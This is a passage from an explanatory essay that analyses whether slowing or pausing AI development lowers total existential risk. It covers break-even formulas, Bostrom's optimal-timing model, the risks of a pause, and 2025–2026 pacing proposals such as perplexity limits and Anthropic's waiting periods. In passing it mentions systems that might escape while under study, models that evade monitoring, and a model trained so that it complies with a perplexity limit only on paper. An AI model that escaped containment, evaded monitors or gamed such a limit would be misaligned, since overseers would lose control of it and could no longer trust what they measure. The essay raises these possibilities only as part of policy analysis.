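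A century can also be dangerous without being unique. If the risk were 10% in each of the next twenty centuries, this century would be no more dangerous than the others, but its risk would still be 10%. The next century might even be more influential than this one, because people would understand the danger better by then.

MacAskill's warning about bias applies to estimates of risk. People who want governments to act may overstate the danger without noticing, and claims that make their authors seem important deserve extra checking. The possibility of bias is a reason to examine the evidence about AI more carefully, but it does not justify assuming that the risk is low.

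Influence depends on what people know and can do, as well as on the danger they face. People in 1348 had very little influence over the Black Death, in MacAskill's sense, because nobody knew how the disease spread. Conversely, a generation that faced almost no risk of extinction could have enormous influence if it built AI systems that preserved its values for everyone who came later.

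## Would slowing AI lower total risk or prolong exposure to other dangers?

Slowing AI would give people more time to make superintelligence safe. It would also leave them exposed for longer to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and any other danger that a safe superintelligence might have ended. A delay lowers total existential risk only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the risk that other dangers add in the meantime.

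### The break-even rule

Suppose that creating AGI today would carry a one-off risk *a* of existential catastrophe, and that waiting *D* years would lower this to *b*. Suppose also that safe AGI would end every other existential risk, and that until then those risks add up at a hazard rate *h*. Humanity's chance of survival is then:

- 1 − *a* if AGI arrives today;
- exp(−*hD*) × (1 − *b*) if AGI arrives after the delay.

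When *hD* is small, exp(−*hD*) is about 1 − *hD*, so waiting improves the odds if

*a* − *b* > *hD*

This slightly overstates how much risk waiting adds, because a catastrophe during the delay makes no difference if AGI would have caused one anyway.

Toby Ord's estimates for all causes other than AI add up to about 9% over a century, or roughly 0.09% a year. A ten-year delay would therefore add at most about 0.9 percentage points of risk from those causes. Ord puts the risk from AI at 10%, so the delay would lower total risk if it brought the AI risk below about 9.1%.

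| Source of the estimates | Risk from AI | Other risk, per year | Cost of a ten-year delay | Share of AI risk the delay must remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 10% | 0.09% | 0.9 points | 9% |
| Domain experts, 2022 tournament | 3% | 0.04% | 0.4 points | 13% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.38% | 0.008% | 0.08 points | 21% |

The figures in the lower two rows are rough, because they come from subtracting each group's median for extinction from AI by 2100 from its median for extinction from all causes. The superforecasters' row is still a useful check, because they thought both AI and the other dangers were much less likely to cause extinction than Ord did. On their figures, a delay would still lower total risk if it removed about a fifth of the AI risk.

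The rule depends most on the assumption that AGI would remove all the other risk. If AGI removed only a third of it, a ten-year delay would add 0.3 percentage points of risk on Ord's figures, instead of 0.9. If AGI also created lasting dangers of its own, the delay would add even less.

Waiting would be more dangerous if *h* rose. Engineered pandemics account for more than a third of Ord's estimate of non-AI risk, and that danger will probably grow as biotechnology becomes cheaper. If *h* rose to 0.5% a year, a ten-year delay would add about five percentage points of non-AI risk, half of Ord's estimate for AI. But AI could make pandemics and nuclear war more likely, so slowing it might also lower *h*.

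On Ord's figures, a two-year delay would add less than 0.2 percentage points of existential risk from other dangers. Two years of well-directed alignment research could probably reduce a 10% risk from AI by at least that much. A convincing case against a short delay therefore has to rely on something other than the added exposure, such as the people who would die while waiting or the ways a slowdown could go wrong.

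### When faster growth reduces risk

Some economists argue that technological progress in general can make humanity safer by shortening its most dangerous period. In the 2020 draft of his growth model, Aschenbrenner concluded that faster growth would raise existential risk at first but improve the chance of long-run survival. But he allowed that catastrophe might be unavoidable at any growth rate if risk grew steeply with the size of the economy and safety research soon ran out of useful ideas.

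Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, gave two reasons for favouring faster growth. First, people would spend less time at each level of technology, including the dangerous ones. Second, Aschenbrenner had earlier argued that richer societies spend more on safety, so that risk eventually falls, and faster growth would bring that safer period forward.

A society that stopped growing would still be at risk from any dangerous technology it already had, such as nuclear weapons. Earlier economic models often overlooked this and assumed that such a society would be perfectly safe. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner found that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

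The first argument treats danger as a state risk, which is lower if people get through the dangerous period faster. Moving faster can instead raise total risk if most of the danger comes from the transition to AGI and the speed leaves less time to prepare. The table uses invented numbers for a society that could reach safe superintelligence in 40 years or in 20.

| Risk | Slow growth (40 years) | Fast growth (20 years) |
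|---|---|---|
| State risk of 0.1% a year | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| Total, if creating AGI adds a 5% risk at either speed | 8.7% | 6.9% |
| Total, if creating AGI adds 5% after slow growth but 10% after fast growth | 8.7% | 11.8% |

Faster growth lowers total risk in the second row and raises it in the third. The two rows differ only in whether speed makes AGI itself more dangerous. That is the main question about AI, and it can't be answered with general models of growth.

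Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument also concerns "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which all technologies advance faster together. But AI is advancing much faster than most of the technologies and institutions that might protect people from it. The argument is weak evidence against slowing only the most advanced AI models, because vaccines, clean indoor air and alignment research could still improve in the meantime.

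The second argument assumes that somebody will choose safety as they grow richer. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that countries may spend on dangerous technology out of fear of conquest, however wealthy they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an economy run by AI. If the AI's values became fixed before anyone realised that growth was adding to existential risk, the AI might underestimate the danger and never pay to reduce it.

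### The people who would die waiting

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks what timing would be best for people alive now, leaving future generations aside. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He compares creating it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

His simplest calculation gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If it gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Creating it at a risk *x* of killing everyone would then raise life expectancy if

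(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33%.

These thresholds compare launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Usually people could also launch it later, when it was safer. Let *a* be the risk at first and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. If people's yearly death rate is *m* before superintelligence and *n* after it, the best delay in Bostrom's model is

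*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*a*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*)]

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. Bostrom sets *m* at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and *n* at 1/1,400. The same formula gives the best delay for humanity's survival if we set *m* to Ord's 0.09% a year and *n* to zero.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Initial AI risk | Best delay for the life expectancy of people now alive | Best delay for humanity's survival |
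|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | None | 20 years |
| 10% | 10% | None | 23 years |
| 50% | 10% | 1.6 years | 6 years |
| 10% | 50% | 9 years | 39 years |
| 50% | 50% | 4 years | 9 years |

The long delays are based on the assumption that safety research would keep improving at the same rate for decades, which is doubtful. But the gap between the last two columns shows how much the results depend on whose interests count. A death from old age is a loss to the person who dies but does not threaten humanity's future.

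Bostrom's model also overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. Its death rate of 2.5% a year would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. The average person has about 40 years left, but most deaths come near the end of that time. At the actual death rate of about 0.8%, the best delay in the table's second row would be more than four years instead of none.

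The best delay also differs from person to person. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about four months for someone who expects to live another ten years, and nearly 13 years for someone who expects another 60. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would generally favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. But allowing for people's caution lengthens the best delay, since most would refuse a coin flip that could either double their remaining life or end it. A treatment for ageing that didn't need superintelligence would also lengthen it.

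In his more detailed models, Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, because researchers can then study the real system and work with its help. He therefore often recommends moving quickly until that point and then pausing for months or a few years, a plan he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would have to recognise the right moment and be able to stop. The plan would be dangerous if an intelligence explosion had already begun, or if the system could escape while researchers were studying it. Employees' reports that some unreleased models are already hard to contain make an earlier slowdown look safer.

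Bostrom does not claim that these calculations settle the matter. In a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he said he had also planned to examine what timing would minimise existential risk, but had left that for future work that might never happen.

### Could a pause backfire?

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. One of the most serious is that less careful developers could overtake careful ones that stop. In an invented example, a careful developer would create AGI with a 5% risk of catastrophe and a careless one with a 15% risk, and the careless one has a 20% chance of getting there first. The overall risk is 7%. If the careful developer pauses and cuts its risk to 3%, the overall risk falls only if the careless developer's chance of getting there first stays below one in three. If that chance rises to 50%, the overall risk rises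 to 9%.

This is a good argument against a long pause by one company, but a weaker one against a short pause by a company with a clear lead. Bostrom finds the short pause relatively attractive, since it needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks the leaders are now only a few months ahead, so a longer pause would need agreement between companies, and eventually between the United States and China. He suggests the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres were idle.

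Another objection is that progress would build up during a pause and then arrive all at once, a problem researchers call an overhang. Suppose companies trained no stronger models for a year but continued their research. If time horizons would otherwise have doubled every 3.6 months, companies would forgo a tenfold increase. If their research let them recover half of those doublings soon after the pause ended, time horizons would jump about 3.2-fold. AI would still be about six months behind where it would have been without the pause, but society would have to adapt to a sudden change.

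Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, reply that an overhang makes a pause harmful only if the later burst of progress does more damage than the extra time prevents. Regulators could also lift the limit gradually. Larsen and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would restrict research on better training methods as well, partly because someone could steal unused discoveries.

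*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Companies could use the rest for safety work or serving customers. The limit would slow both the discovery of new methods and the training of new models, but a company that abandoned it could quickly switch its computers back to capabilities work.

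A pause could also become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom suggests that if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, each generation may postpone the launch again. A permanent ban could be an existential catastrophe if it kept humanity from reaching most of its potential. A government powerful enough to enforce such a ban everywhere might also become impossible to remove.

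An expiry date would help keep a pause from becoming permanent, because supporters would have to win the argument again to extend it. But a fixed date could force a launch before the system was safe. Ending the pause only once a system passes a safety test would avoid that problem, but a test that no system could pass would make the pause permanent. Rivalry makes a permanent pause unlikely at present, and the more common worry is that nobody will pause at all.

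### Current proposals

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that their proposed treaty has no end date, though they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a narrower statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The ban would not cover less capable AI, so medical research could continue with existing tools. But it had no end date, and its conditions might take decades to meet.

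Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to show the behaviour that now worries researchers. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment now could greatly reduce the risk. His view fits Bostrom's that extra time is more useful when researchers have advanced systems to study, though Amodei wants to slow down before AGI arrives.

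In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposed laws requiring risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside AI companies, along with limits on using AI to improve AI. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

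If a company produced a new generation of models every six months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 8%, and a 90-day wait by at most 49%. The effect would be smaller in practice because researchers could keep using the previous model. Anthropic's own limit therefore matters mainly as a precedent, while the proposed legal limit could noticeably slow progress.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. Passing each limit would require evidence of adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and say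 that OpenAI's September pause in training and testing its most capable models came at "a real competitive cost".

They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had recommended this a week earlier. A limit would forbid training a model to a perplexity below some value until people could monitor such models well enough. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number and, unlike many tests, has no maximum score that models soon reach.

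Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea on 4 December but described three weaknesses, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out:

- Because perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, a limit could stop the weaker of two models first. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3 model, but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general ability while o3 scored 149.
- Companies could change how they train a model so that its perplexity looked worse while its abilities stayed the same.
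- Companies might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of the second weakness. A company could build a very capable model that gave the letter Z a probability of zero and so never wrote it. The model's perplexity on any text containing a Z would be infinite, so it would comply with any perplexity limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

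Kaplan would therefore also track a fully trained model's abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two reflect the danger more directly than perplexity does, but are harder to measure. Larsen and colleagues share many of his concerns and suspect that further training may already be enough to turn existing base models into superhuman AI researchers. They still support a perplexity limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because companies could add other measures after agreeing on that one.

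Enforcement is a bigger gap than the choice of measure. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. A shared limit could protect the public from dangerous models, but it could also protect the leading companies from competition. Amodei's plan would put outside evaluators in every leading company and give governments a role. Altman and Brockman have not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.
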